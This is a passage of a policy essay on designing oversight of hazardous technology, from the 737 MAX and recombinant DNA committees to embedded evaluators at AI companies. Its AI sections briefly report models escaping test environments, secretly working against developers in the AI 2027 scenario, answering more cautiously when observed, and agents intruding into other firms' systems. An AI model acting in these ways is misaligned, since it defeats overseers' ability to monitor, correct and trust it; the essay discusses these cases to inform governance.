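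The FAA still delegates some of the work, but it now keeps more of the difficult parts. It approved a smaller version, the MAX-7, on 3 August 2026, and said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerting (FAA, 2026). It had also required changes to the flight-control software, the alerts and the engines' anti-ice system. The review took almost ten years, though the new law accounts for only part of that time.

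A company can still influence a test after the regulator takes it over. When the FAA was deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again, it ran its own simulator tests of how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests. A regulator that takes over such a test also needs to choose the pilots and write their instructions.

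### The door plug

An aircraft with an approved design can still leave the factory with parts missing. On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet, six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The plug fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. Eight of the 177 people aboard suffered minor injuries, according to CBS News.

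Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug and closed it again without four bolts, any one of which could have prevented the accident. Investigators never found the bolts or learned who had refitted the plug, as Michigan Public (2025) reports. Boeing's procedures reserved this job for specific technicians, none of whom was at work at the time. Nobody documented the job properly, so no quality inspector checked it, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. The board blamed Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its workers. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies should have been evident to the FAA too.

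In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so the FAA itself issued the certificate for this aircraft, which Boeing delivered in October 2023. Delegating the final check to Boeing therefore does not explain this accident. An inspector looking at the finished cabin could not see that bolts were missing behind the wall, and had no record suggesting that anyone should look there.

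The FAA then sent more inspectors to Boeing's plant near Seattle and to the supplier in Kansas that made the fuselages. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* records that an audit finished in March 2024 found Boeing was breaking manufacturing requirements, and that the agency told the company to produce a recovery plan. The FAA also capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025, when it raised the cap to 42. Limiting output is a useful form of stop power because a regulator can do it without closing a factory or grounding safe aircraft.

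Adding inspectors is of limited use if nobody follows up on what they find. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA's methods for following up were not effective. According to Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*, the NTSB recommended stronger surveillance of manufacturing and urged Boeing to redesign the door plug, refit existing aircraft and keep better track of the parts its workers remove. The board also had to repeat some earlier recommendations to the FAA.

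### What Boeing has regained

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegation programme for three years. From 29 September, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2025). On 20 July 2026 the FAA restored Boeing's authority to issue the certificates for all aircraft of both types. Boeing was increasing production at the time (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*).

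The FAA (2026) explained that over eight months its findings about production quality had been comparable whichever of the two issued the certificates. Alternating weeks made a sensible trial, since both sides were judging the output of the same factories. But the trial could reveal little about rare defects. Suppose that Boeing certified 200 aircraft in its weeks, and that one aircraft in 500 had a fault as serious as the missing bolts. The chance that none of the 200 had such a fault would be

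(499/500)<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.67.

The trial would then have had a two in three chance of including no such aircraft. The FAA's other reason is stronger. It wants its inspectors to spend more time earlier in the manufacturing process, when somebody might have seen the door plug before the wall panel covered it.

### Reopening a permission

The MAX's history suggests that regulators should reconsider a permission when the product changes. The officials who took MCAS out of the manual relied on a description of it that had become outdated that day. Manufacturers have a reason to call a change minor, but a regulator that reviewed every change would soon have no time for the important ones.

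A rule could instead list in advance the changes that matter, such as giving an automatic system more power over the controls or removing a protection on which the safety analysis depended. The manufacturer would have to report any such change to every office that had relied on the old description, and each office's approval would lapse until it had reviewed the change. DOT OIG recommended in 2021 that the FAA update its rule on changed products to deal with new technology in old models. The FAA agreed, but DOT OIG still lists the recommendation as open.

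Reopening can also affect products already in use. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA's approval of the MAX 10, the largest version, on 20 October 2026 triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. Such requirements cost airlines money, but without them passengers on older aircraft would not benefit from what the regulator had learned.

### Passing information between stages

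Separate permissions work badly if each office sees only its own file. In August 2017, after the MAX had entered service, Boeing told its supplier that an alert in the FAA-approved design was not working on most of the fleet. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle sensors gave conflicting readings. A delegate accepted Boeing's plan to postpone the repair until 2020. A year after the discovery, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but neither the FAA nor the pilots knew that the aircraft did not match the approved design.

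One part of the FAA certifies aircraft and another decides what training pilots need. The House Transportation Committee found that poor communication between offices had kept staff from fully understanding MCAS.

The door plug inspection depended on somebody first recording the work. Nobody did, so the inspection did not happen and everything looked normal. Boeing might have met even the Navy's SUBSAFE standard of proof with a record of the plug's original installation. A better rule would require somebody to confirm that the bolts are in place just before workers cover them, whatever the earlier records show.

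### Difficulties with AI

Aircraft makers need permission even for test flights. The FAA issues experimental certificates for research and development case by case, and its rules restrict test flights to open water or thinly populated land. AI has no settled equivalent, and a rule requiring permission only for release would have applied too late to Claude Mythos Preview.

An AI version of aviation's experimental certificate would cover testing and internal use. It might limit the computers a model can run on, its connections to the internet and the tasks that staff can give it. But a model is harder to keep track of than a test aircraft, because one that is good at hacking may be able to escape its test environment. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, so the first permission would have to depend on the developer's precautions, such as how well it isolates the model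 and who can shut it down. A second decision would follow once there are test results.

Reopening permissions is also harder. Regulators have amended the 737's certificate about a dozen times in nearly sixty years, but an AI developer may alter a model, its instructions or its tools many times in a single year. Most of these changes are harmless. A change should reopen a permission when it gives the software more power to act, as the MCAS redesign did. Examples are letting a model spend money, work for longer without supervision, or change the systems that monitor it.

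Production needs less inspection for AI models than for aircraft, because every copy of a model file is the same, while individual aircraft can have assembly errors. But a fault in one copy is also in all the others, and a regulator can't stop people from using copies they have already downloaded.

An AI regulator would probably have to delegate, because many of the people who understand the newest models work for their developers. It should therefore make its delegates report any dangerous test result directly to it, even if no rule requires that test, and before their colleagues decide whether the result matters. If Boeing's delegates had had this duty, the FAA would probably have heard about the ten-second response before it certified the MAX.

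## Choosing the members and the voting rule

The founders of a committee that oversees a hazardous technology have to choose its members, decide who will appoint them, and set how many votes it takes to approve or stop the work. These choices depend on one another. A single critic has little power on a committee that decides by majority, but can block the work if approval must be unanimous. The right to appoint even one member therefore gives much more influence under a unanimity rule.

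### Kinds of member

*Technical experts* can tell whether a test measured the right thing. Japan's nuclear regulator lacked such experts and had to rely on the company it was regulating. But experts usually come from the field they oversee, where they have colleagues, grants and hopes of promotion. A witness quoted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) warned that scientists can hardly trust themselves to be altruistic about their own work, because they can too easily argue that it matters most. The witness wanted review committees to include people from outside the two specialities that did most of the research.

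*Promoters' representatives* know what a safeguard would cost and whether engineers could build it. A firm that took part in a decision also has less excuse for resisting it. However, these members have money at stake, and they hear the other members' doubts early enough to prepare answers. A committee can get most of the benefit by questioning promoters' representatives without giving them a vote.

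*Public members* gain nothing from an approval and may live near the hazard. They can also judge questions on which experts have no special authority, such as how much risk a town should accept for the sake of research. But they learn the facts from people who want their vote, and may side with whoever explains things best.

*Government officials* bring legal powers, money and secret information. They also bring their superiors' priorities, which may change after an election.

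### Representing an interest

Knowing about an interest is different from representing it. A doctor who understands how infections spread can advise a laboratory, but represents its neighbours only if they, or somebody who answers to them, chose the doctor and can choose someone else next time.

Committees need representatives to settle conflicts between groups and experts to settle questions of fact. Experts who have to settle a conflict between groups will probably follow their own sympathies without admitting it. Representatives who have to settle a question of fact may bargain over the answer, as the Navy and the Energy Department arguably did when they chose the explosive for the W88 warhead. Some bodies reserve seats for each side, including the one that polices American stockbrokers, which has both industry and public members on its board.

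Appointers can weaken either kind of member by picking people who will go along with them. One protection is to let outsiders draw up the list of candidates. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president nominate members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The list narrows the president's choice but doesn't remove it. An AI company's board that picks its own safety committee has no such list unless it asks outsiders for one.

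### The committees on recombinant DNA

*Recombinant DNA* is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put it into bacteria, and some feared that this might create a new disease. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, to set up an advisory committee.

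NIH set up the committee that year, and it drafted the safety rules that NIH released on 23 June 1976. The committee could only advise the NIH director, who made the decisions and whose agency was paying for the research. Nearly all the first members were scientists. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged the committee to 25 and brought in more people from fields such as law, ethics and public health. Even with the new members, NIH relaxed the rules several times over the next few years, as experiments did not reveal the dangers that people had feared.

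On the day NIH released its rules, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing about a laboratory that Harvard planned to build for this work. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 at a second hearing in July for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments. It also voted to create a review board. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by three months.

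The city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a memorandum how he chose the members (City of Cambridge (1976)). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral residents, because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists, because they were the ones disagreeing about the danger and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject but had not made up their minds. He therefore chose residents from different parts of the city. The eight he named included a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

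The board could request reports and laboratory plans from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval. Its job was to advise the city's health commissioner, whom Sullivan had also made its chairman. The commissioner would therefore have led the board that advised him, but by the time it reported, the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, was chairman (Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*).

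Cambridge Day, which counts seven members instead of eight, says they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. None had experience in biological research. In December they agreed unanimously that the work should go ahead under a version of NIH's rules. Cambridge Day adds that the supporters had the existing data on their side and the more polished argument. Only the data were a good reason to agree with them, but a lay board can't easily tell whether the data or the polish persuaded it.

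The council passed the board's recommendations into law by nine votes to none in February 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) added several safeguards to NIH's rules. Laboratories had to test altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect whether any survived in workers' intestines. A new city committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories. The ordinance banned the most hazardous class of experiment. It also let the health commissioner close a laboratory that broke the rules, so the residents' advice led to a power to stop research, though an official held it.

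The ordinance also required each university's own safety committee to include at least one person from the community with no tie to the university. The city's Health Policy Board had to approve the choice, so a university could not pick a sympathetic resident on its own.

In 1980 the council revived the residents' board to study factories that would use recombinant DNA (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The council had approved research, but commercial production raised new questions.

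### Local committees in 2026

Most of this work in the United States still goes before a biosafety committee at the university or hospital doing it. NIH requires these committees to publish the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025, so anyone can now see how they vote (NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*).

The *IBC Minutes* (2026) of the VA Greater Los Angeles Healthcare System, a group of hospitals for military veterans, record a February meeting of its biosafety committee. Nine voting members attended, two of them community representatives. They agreed to approve most projects for three years at a time, but to review every year any research that somebody might misuse. The two representatives could not have blocked this decision. The committee had eleven other voting members and needed only seven for a quorum, so by numbers alone it could have met without either of them.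 But community members can still make scientists explain a risk in plain language, and can have an objection recorded where the neighbours will see it.

In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace its rules with a broader policy covering natural germs and toxins as well as altered organisms. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would give each committee at least five members, including at least two who are unaffiliated with the institution, to represent the surrounding community. On a committee of five, these two could block a project only if approval took four of the five votes. The institution would appoint them without the city's approval, so in this respect the draft is weaker than the Cambridge ordinance of 1977.

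The draft forbids members from reviewing a project in which they take part or have a financial interest, though they may answer the committee's questions. But they would still count towards the quorum. If three members made up a quorum and two of them had to stand aside, one person could approve the project.

NIH would also let a single member or a small group approve several classes of lower-risk research on the committee's behalf, which the current rules forbid, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026). This would give the full committee more time to review dangerous research. But the community members might hear of an approval only after it was granted, so the choice of that single member would matter more than most other appointments. In return, institutions would have to publish all their incident reports, which people must now request under freedom of information law.

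NIH took comments until 19 October. According to its slides (NIH, 2026), it plans to publish the final policy in the autumn of 2026, and the policy would take effect six months later.

An institution's employees and neighbours no longer have the final say over its most dangerous experiments, which could harm people far away. A federal policy of July 2026 bars government money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes work that could make a germ more harmful or harder to treat. A project that might qualify as such research can still get money, but only after reviews by its own institution, by the government and by an independent third-party body that serves all the agencies (Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026)).

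### How many objections should stop a release

Suppose that a board of five votes on whether a company may release a product. Each member objects to a dangerous release with probability 0.7 and to a safe one with probability 0.1, and each judges independently. If it takes three objections to stop a release, the board's chance of stopping a dangerous one is

10 × 0.7<sup>3</sup> × 0.3<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.7<sup>4</sup> × 0.3 + 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.84.

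The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five objections. The same method gives the other figures in the table. In the last column, two of the five members never object, perhaps because the company chose them.

| Objections needed | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases stopped | Dangerous releases stopped if two members never object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 41% | 97% |
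| 2 | 97% | 8% | 78% |
| 3 | 84% | 0.9% | 34% |

The best rule depends on how common dangerous releases are and how much damage they do. Suppose 5 in every 100 releases are dangerous. Requiring two objections to block a release instead of three would stop about 0.7 more dangerous releases and 7 more safe ones per 100. This change is worthwhile if letting a dangerous product through does more than about 10 times the harm of blocking a safe one. Going from two objections to one is worthwhile only if letting a dangerous product through does more than about 220 times the harm. That may well be true of a product that could kill thousands of people, but it is not true of most products.

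Captured seats do the most damage under the three-objection rule, because all three remaining members must then object to stop a release. A founder who does not trust the appointments should therefore require fewer objections. But a low threshold is easy to abuse. Under the one-objection rule, a rival company could block every release by getting one loyal member onto the board.

On a five-member board, requiring two objections to stop a release is the same as requiring four votes to approve it, as long as everyone votes. An absent member in effect counts against the release when the rule requires approvals, and in its favour when the rule requires objections. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that her AI board require fewer approvals for reversible changes, which is sensible because the board can correct a mistake.

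### Whether more members make a board safer

The example assumes that each member adds a separate chance of catching a danger. The political scientist Martin Landau made the general case for this kind of duplication in 1969. He describes a flight whose pilot landed safely despite a damaged rudder, because other features of the aircraft could make up for it. He thought public administration needed this kind of backup too. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces a passage in which he argues that an organisation with the smallest possible number of parts could not detect its own errors.

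Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, gave reasons for doubt in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the American government to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan argued that extra guards could make a site less secure, and his three reasons apply to committees as well:

- *Common-mode error*: one fault can defeat every check at once. Members with the same training may all overlook the same flaw.
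- *Social shirking*: each person relies on the others. A member who expects a colleague to read the technical appendix may not read it.
- *Overcompensation*: people who feel protected take more risks. A company may submit a less careful design if it expects the board to find the mistakes.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three.

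Shirking can cancel the benefit of a larger board. If members rely on one another and each one's chance of objecting to a dangerous release falls from 0.7 to 0.4, a five-member board that needs three objections stops only 32 per cent of such releases, compared with 70 per cent for one careful person working alone.

Landau's argument therefore holds when the members fail for different reasons. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, points out that earlier researchers took each agency's behaviour as fixed, so they could not consider whether agencies would compete or leave the work to each other. A chair can discourage shirking by giving each member part of the evidence to check and by collecting written judgements before anybody speaks. Shared blind spots are harder to deal with because members don't know they have them. Sullivan's mixture of an engineer, a nurse and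 a former mayor is a reasonable precaution, provided the committee also has somebody who understands the biology.

### Committees that see more than the sponsor

No voting rule helps if the members never see the decisive evidence. Suppose that the company withholds it in a fifth of dangerous cases, and that nobody objects without it. Even if all five members are active and one objection is enough, the board stops only

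0.8 × 99.8% ≈ 80%

of dangerous releases. With three objections needed, it stops 67 per cent. Adding members or lowering the threshold cannot raise the figure above 80 per cent. The FAA was in this position when it certified the 737 MAX without hearing about the test pilot's ten-second response.

Medical researchers have found a way round this for some clinical trials. In a *double-blind* trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the new drug and who is receiving a placebo, an inactive substitute. The sponsor, usually the drug's manufacturer, doesn't know either. A separate monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians looks at the results for each group during the trial, and can recommend stopping early if the drug is doing harm or is already clearly working. The sponsor normally makes the final decision, but would find it hard to justify continuing after a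 warning that patients were dying.

In 1989 such a committee was monitoring a large American trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Many doctors already prescribed the drugs and expected them to save lives. The committee found that patients taking either of two drugs in the trial were dying at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo, and the trial stopped using both. The committee succeeded despite the general opinion in its field because it could compare deaths in two groups instead of relying on its members' hunches.

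Because the sponsor has not seen the results, it cannot withhold them, make them look better, or change a trial midway in response to disappointing early figures. But the committee sees only what the trial records, so it can still miss a side effect that nobody measured.

These committees take time and money, and NIH is considering when they are necessary. A draft policy of 2 November 2026 would require an approved safety-monitoring plan for all the clinical research NIH supports, but the amount of independent monitoring would depend on each study's risk (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *NIH proposes one safety-monitoring standard for all its clinical research*).

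### A fictional vote on AI

The outcome of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, depends on a committee vote. Researchers at an invented American company, OpenBrain, find evidence that their newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. After somebody leaks this to the press, the government puts several officials on an Oversight Committee with the company's leaders. The committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using the model. The evidence is alarming but inconclusive, and a Chinese competitor is only a few months behind.

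The scenario "AI 2027" has two endings. In one, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it votes 8–2 to slow down and investigate, and people stay in control of the technology.

A two-thirds rule would have changed the first ending, because continuing would have required seven votes. The choice of members is harder to fix. The executives want to keep their lead over the Chinese company and the officials want to keep America's lead over China, so fear of falling behind could sway both groups. Sagan would recognise this as a common-mode error, and a larger committee of the same kinds of people would still have it. A member whose job did not depend on winning the race would add more independence than several extra executives or officials.

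## Securing information, money and tenure

An oversight committee with well-chosen members and a sensible voting rule can still fail if it lacks information, secure funding or secure tenure for its members. Without access to the evidence, it learns of faults from accidents and journalists. If its funding is insecure, it investigates fewer questions or rushes its work. Members who can be dismissed over unwelcome findings either stop disagreeing with whoever can dismiss them or lose their seats.

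### Documents, visits and permanent presence

Reading what a firm sends is the way to oversee it that takes the fewest resources. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, relied largely on this method in 2025 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR saw an unredacted copy of the report and a draft of an internal review, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. Reviewers who work this way can tell whether the firm's reasoning is coherent, but they will struggle to find a problem that the firm left out.

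Scheduled inspection lets overseers look for themselves, but only while they are there. Suppose that inspectors spend one week in every 91 days at a site, and that the firm switches off a safety monitor for five days. If the visit comes at a random time, the chance that the two periods overlap is

(7 + 5 − 1) ÷ 91 ≈ 12%.

If the firm knows the dates in advance and wants to hide the lapse, the chance is close to zero.

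Resident inspectors work full-time at the site they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting its own staff at American reactors in the late 1970s, and a plant typically has two, according to *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026). NRC rules require the operator to give them office space and the same access as a regular employee, and forbid it to warn workers that an inspector has arrived. The NRC pays the inspectors and moves them to another site after some years so that they don't grow too attached to the people they check. One NRC staff member told Nilsen that the agency's inspectors had found things the plants had missed, some of them significant.

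Inspectors can miss a hazard even when they work on site. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had resident inspectors, but in 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held the pressure. The NRC had failed to follow up earlier signs of the leak, and had given the company several extra weeks before it had to shut down the reactor and look for damage.

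### Embedded evaluators in AI companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider with continuing access inside an AI developer. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match him. The White House accord that both companies signed later that month also calls for independent assessment. Desai (2026), whose firm sells such assessments, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define independence.

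Anthropic delivered much of its promise within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto a finding, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. The company compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike a bank, which can't send its inspectors away, Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily.

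By 5 November METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Both reviews assessed the company's own account. METR is also investigating incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. That investigation will be a harder test of METR's access, because Anthropic has more reason to dislike the result.

OpenAI has given less. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, before Altman's promise, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked under escort on OpenAI's premises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

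In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, the company named four assessors:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, will send six people for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks.
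- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks on site to judge OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. This makes it more of a contractor than an overseer.

None of the four groups has the access an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that nobody can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo's access covers only the models,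 periods and questions that it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are well chosen but notes that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Some caution is reasonable in a trial, since the assessors will see secrets that rivals would like to have. But a company that approves which employees the assessors interview can exclude those with something alarming to report.

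### Short tests and confidential terms

Evaluators have complained for some time that they get access to models too late. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release, and it later had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before that model's release in April. Embedding evaluators during training partly addresses this complaint, though a six-week visit can still end before the behaviour they want to study appears.

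Confidentiality affects what readers can conclude from a report. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR stated this at the top of the summary. If three in ten evaluations are unfavourable and a company blocks two of them, readers see eight reports, seven of them favourable, and think better of the models than they should.

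Apollo can partly remedy this because it may publish its conclusions, explain how OpenAI's redactions affect them, and list the questions it couldn't assess. But it can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that, so readers at least know where to be suspicious.

Working closely with a company's staff can also weaken an auditor's independence. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks will find it harder to criticise staff they have befriended. The NRC's rotation of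 inspectors is a sensible way to address this, and the conflict disclosures and "cool off" periods in OpenAI's protocols may also help.

An evaluator who works through an AI laboratory employee's account might see a more cautious model than the public does. Transluce found that some models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory, though the effect was small on average.

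### Employees who report concerns

Employees can tell an evaluator where to look, but they may be afraid to. Thezvi writes that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on a July incident in which the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. The stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give other employees a reason to say less to the new assessors.

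American nuclear law protects plant workers who report safety concerns to their employer or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and lets them seek reinstatement through the Department of Labor. A California law for large AI developers, in force since January 2026, gives special protection mainly to employees whose job is to manage catastrophic risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a danger may have less protection. A good rule would cover anyone who reports a serious hazard to an authorised evaluator, and would make the employer prove that a later dismissal had another cause.

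### Who pays

An overseer can be funded by taxes, by compulsory fees on firms, or by customers who want its verdict. Taxes free the overseer from financial dependence on the industry, but leave it dependent on legislators who may want to save money or please a large employer. Compulsory fees put the cost on the industry, and they prevent a firm that dislikes a decision from taking its money to another overseer, as a customer paying for a verdict could.

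Credit-rating agencies show what can go wrong when those being assessed pay the assessor. The agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and they used to sell these judgements to investors. Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds and found that Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged borrowers. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

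In the years before 2008, a bank selling securities built from home loans could approach several credit rating agencies and pay the most generous one to rate them. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Payment by the banks was only part of the cause. The agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. But an agency that doubted its model had little reason to say so, because the bank would take its business to a rival.

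Drug-review fees are harder to judge. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration, which agreed in return to complete most reviews by set dates. The fee is due whatever the agency decides, so the agency loses no fee by refusing a drug. However, Congress has to renew the scheme every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry.

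Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe took away at most about 56,000. In the same year, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The agency disputed their data. Both findings could be right, since quick reviews may help patients overall even if the deadline leads the agency to approve some drugs that it should have reviewed for another month. If so, the deadline is the problem, and the agency could keep the fees and allow itself more time for doubtful cases.

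AI evaluators that charged for their work would be in a weak position because they would have so few customers. If an evaluator had three clients who paid equally, losing one would cut its income by a third, compared with a third of 1 per cent if it had 300. METR avoids this problem by taking no payment for its evaluations, as its *Featured Research* explains, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It still needs the companies to grant it access and free use of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, so either could replace a troublesome one even if doing so wouldn't reduce that evaluator's income.

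Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. The two also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in, or depend on, the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but its managers still have a valuable relationship to protect.

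### Fixed terms and dismissal

A fixed term protects a member only if nobody can end it early over a disagreement. The NRC's five commissioners serve five-year terms, with one term ending each year. A president who replaced them only as their terms expired would need between two and three years to choose a majority, while one who can dismiss them at will could do so in a day.

For ninety years American law protected such commissioners from dismissal without cause. Congress had allowed presidents to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business practices, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this rule in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the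 Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the dismissals were lawful and the protection unconstitutional.

Voters can't remove a commissioner, so the majority argued that if the president can't either, nobody the voters chose answers for that commissioner's mistakes. Chief Justice John Roberts cited Alexander Hamilton's view that dividing executive power among several people tends to conceal faults. The Court also doubted that commissioners protected from removal are truly independent, because they often become more obedient to Congress. The argument about responsibility is a serious one for a safety regulator too, because experts alone shouldn't decide how much risk to accept for cheaper electricity.

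Business Report's *Supreme Court redefines presidential authority over independent agencies* recounts the dissenting justices' warning about political influence over regulators. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the result a power "unknown even to the English Crown", according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). The best reason to insulate safety regulators from political control is that a president gets credit for a new reactor before the next election, while an accident may happen under a successor. Voters also struggle to tell a careful regulator from a lucky one, so their control works least well where the hazard is rare and severe. It would make sense to let elected officials set the acceptable level of risk in public and let experts with protected tenure judge whether a particular reactor meets it.

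Congress can no longer easily protect members of federal bodies from dismissal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor, told the ABA Journal that the language of the Supreme Court's opinion was exceptionally broad. But the Court left room for bodies that exercise no executive power, and did not decide whether the Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day it ruled that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve official argue her case before dismissing her (Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). A federal body that only gives advice might therefore keep protected members, while one that can refuse a licence or stop work probably can't. Founders who want a body with both protected members and such powers may have to look to state law or to private bodies.

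Rules about party balance have also weakened. A law may cap the seats one party holds, but a president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. The 2025 dismissals left the FTC with two commissioners, both Republicans, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026).

### The American nuclear regulator since 2025

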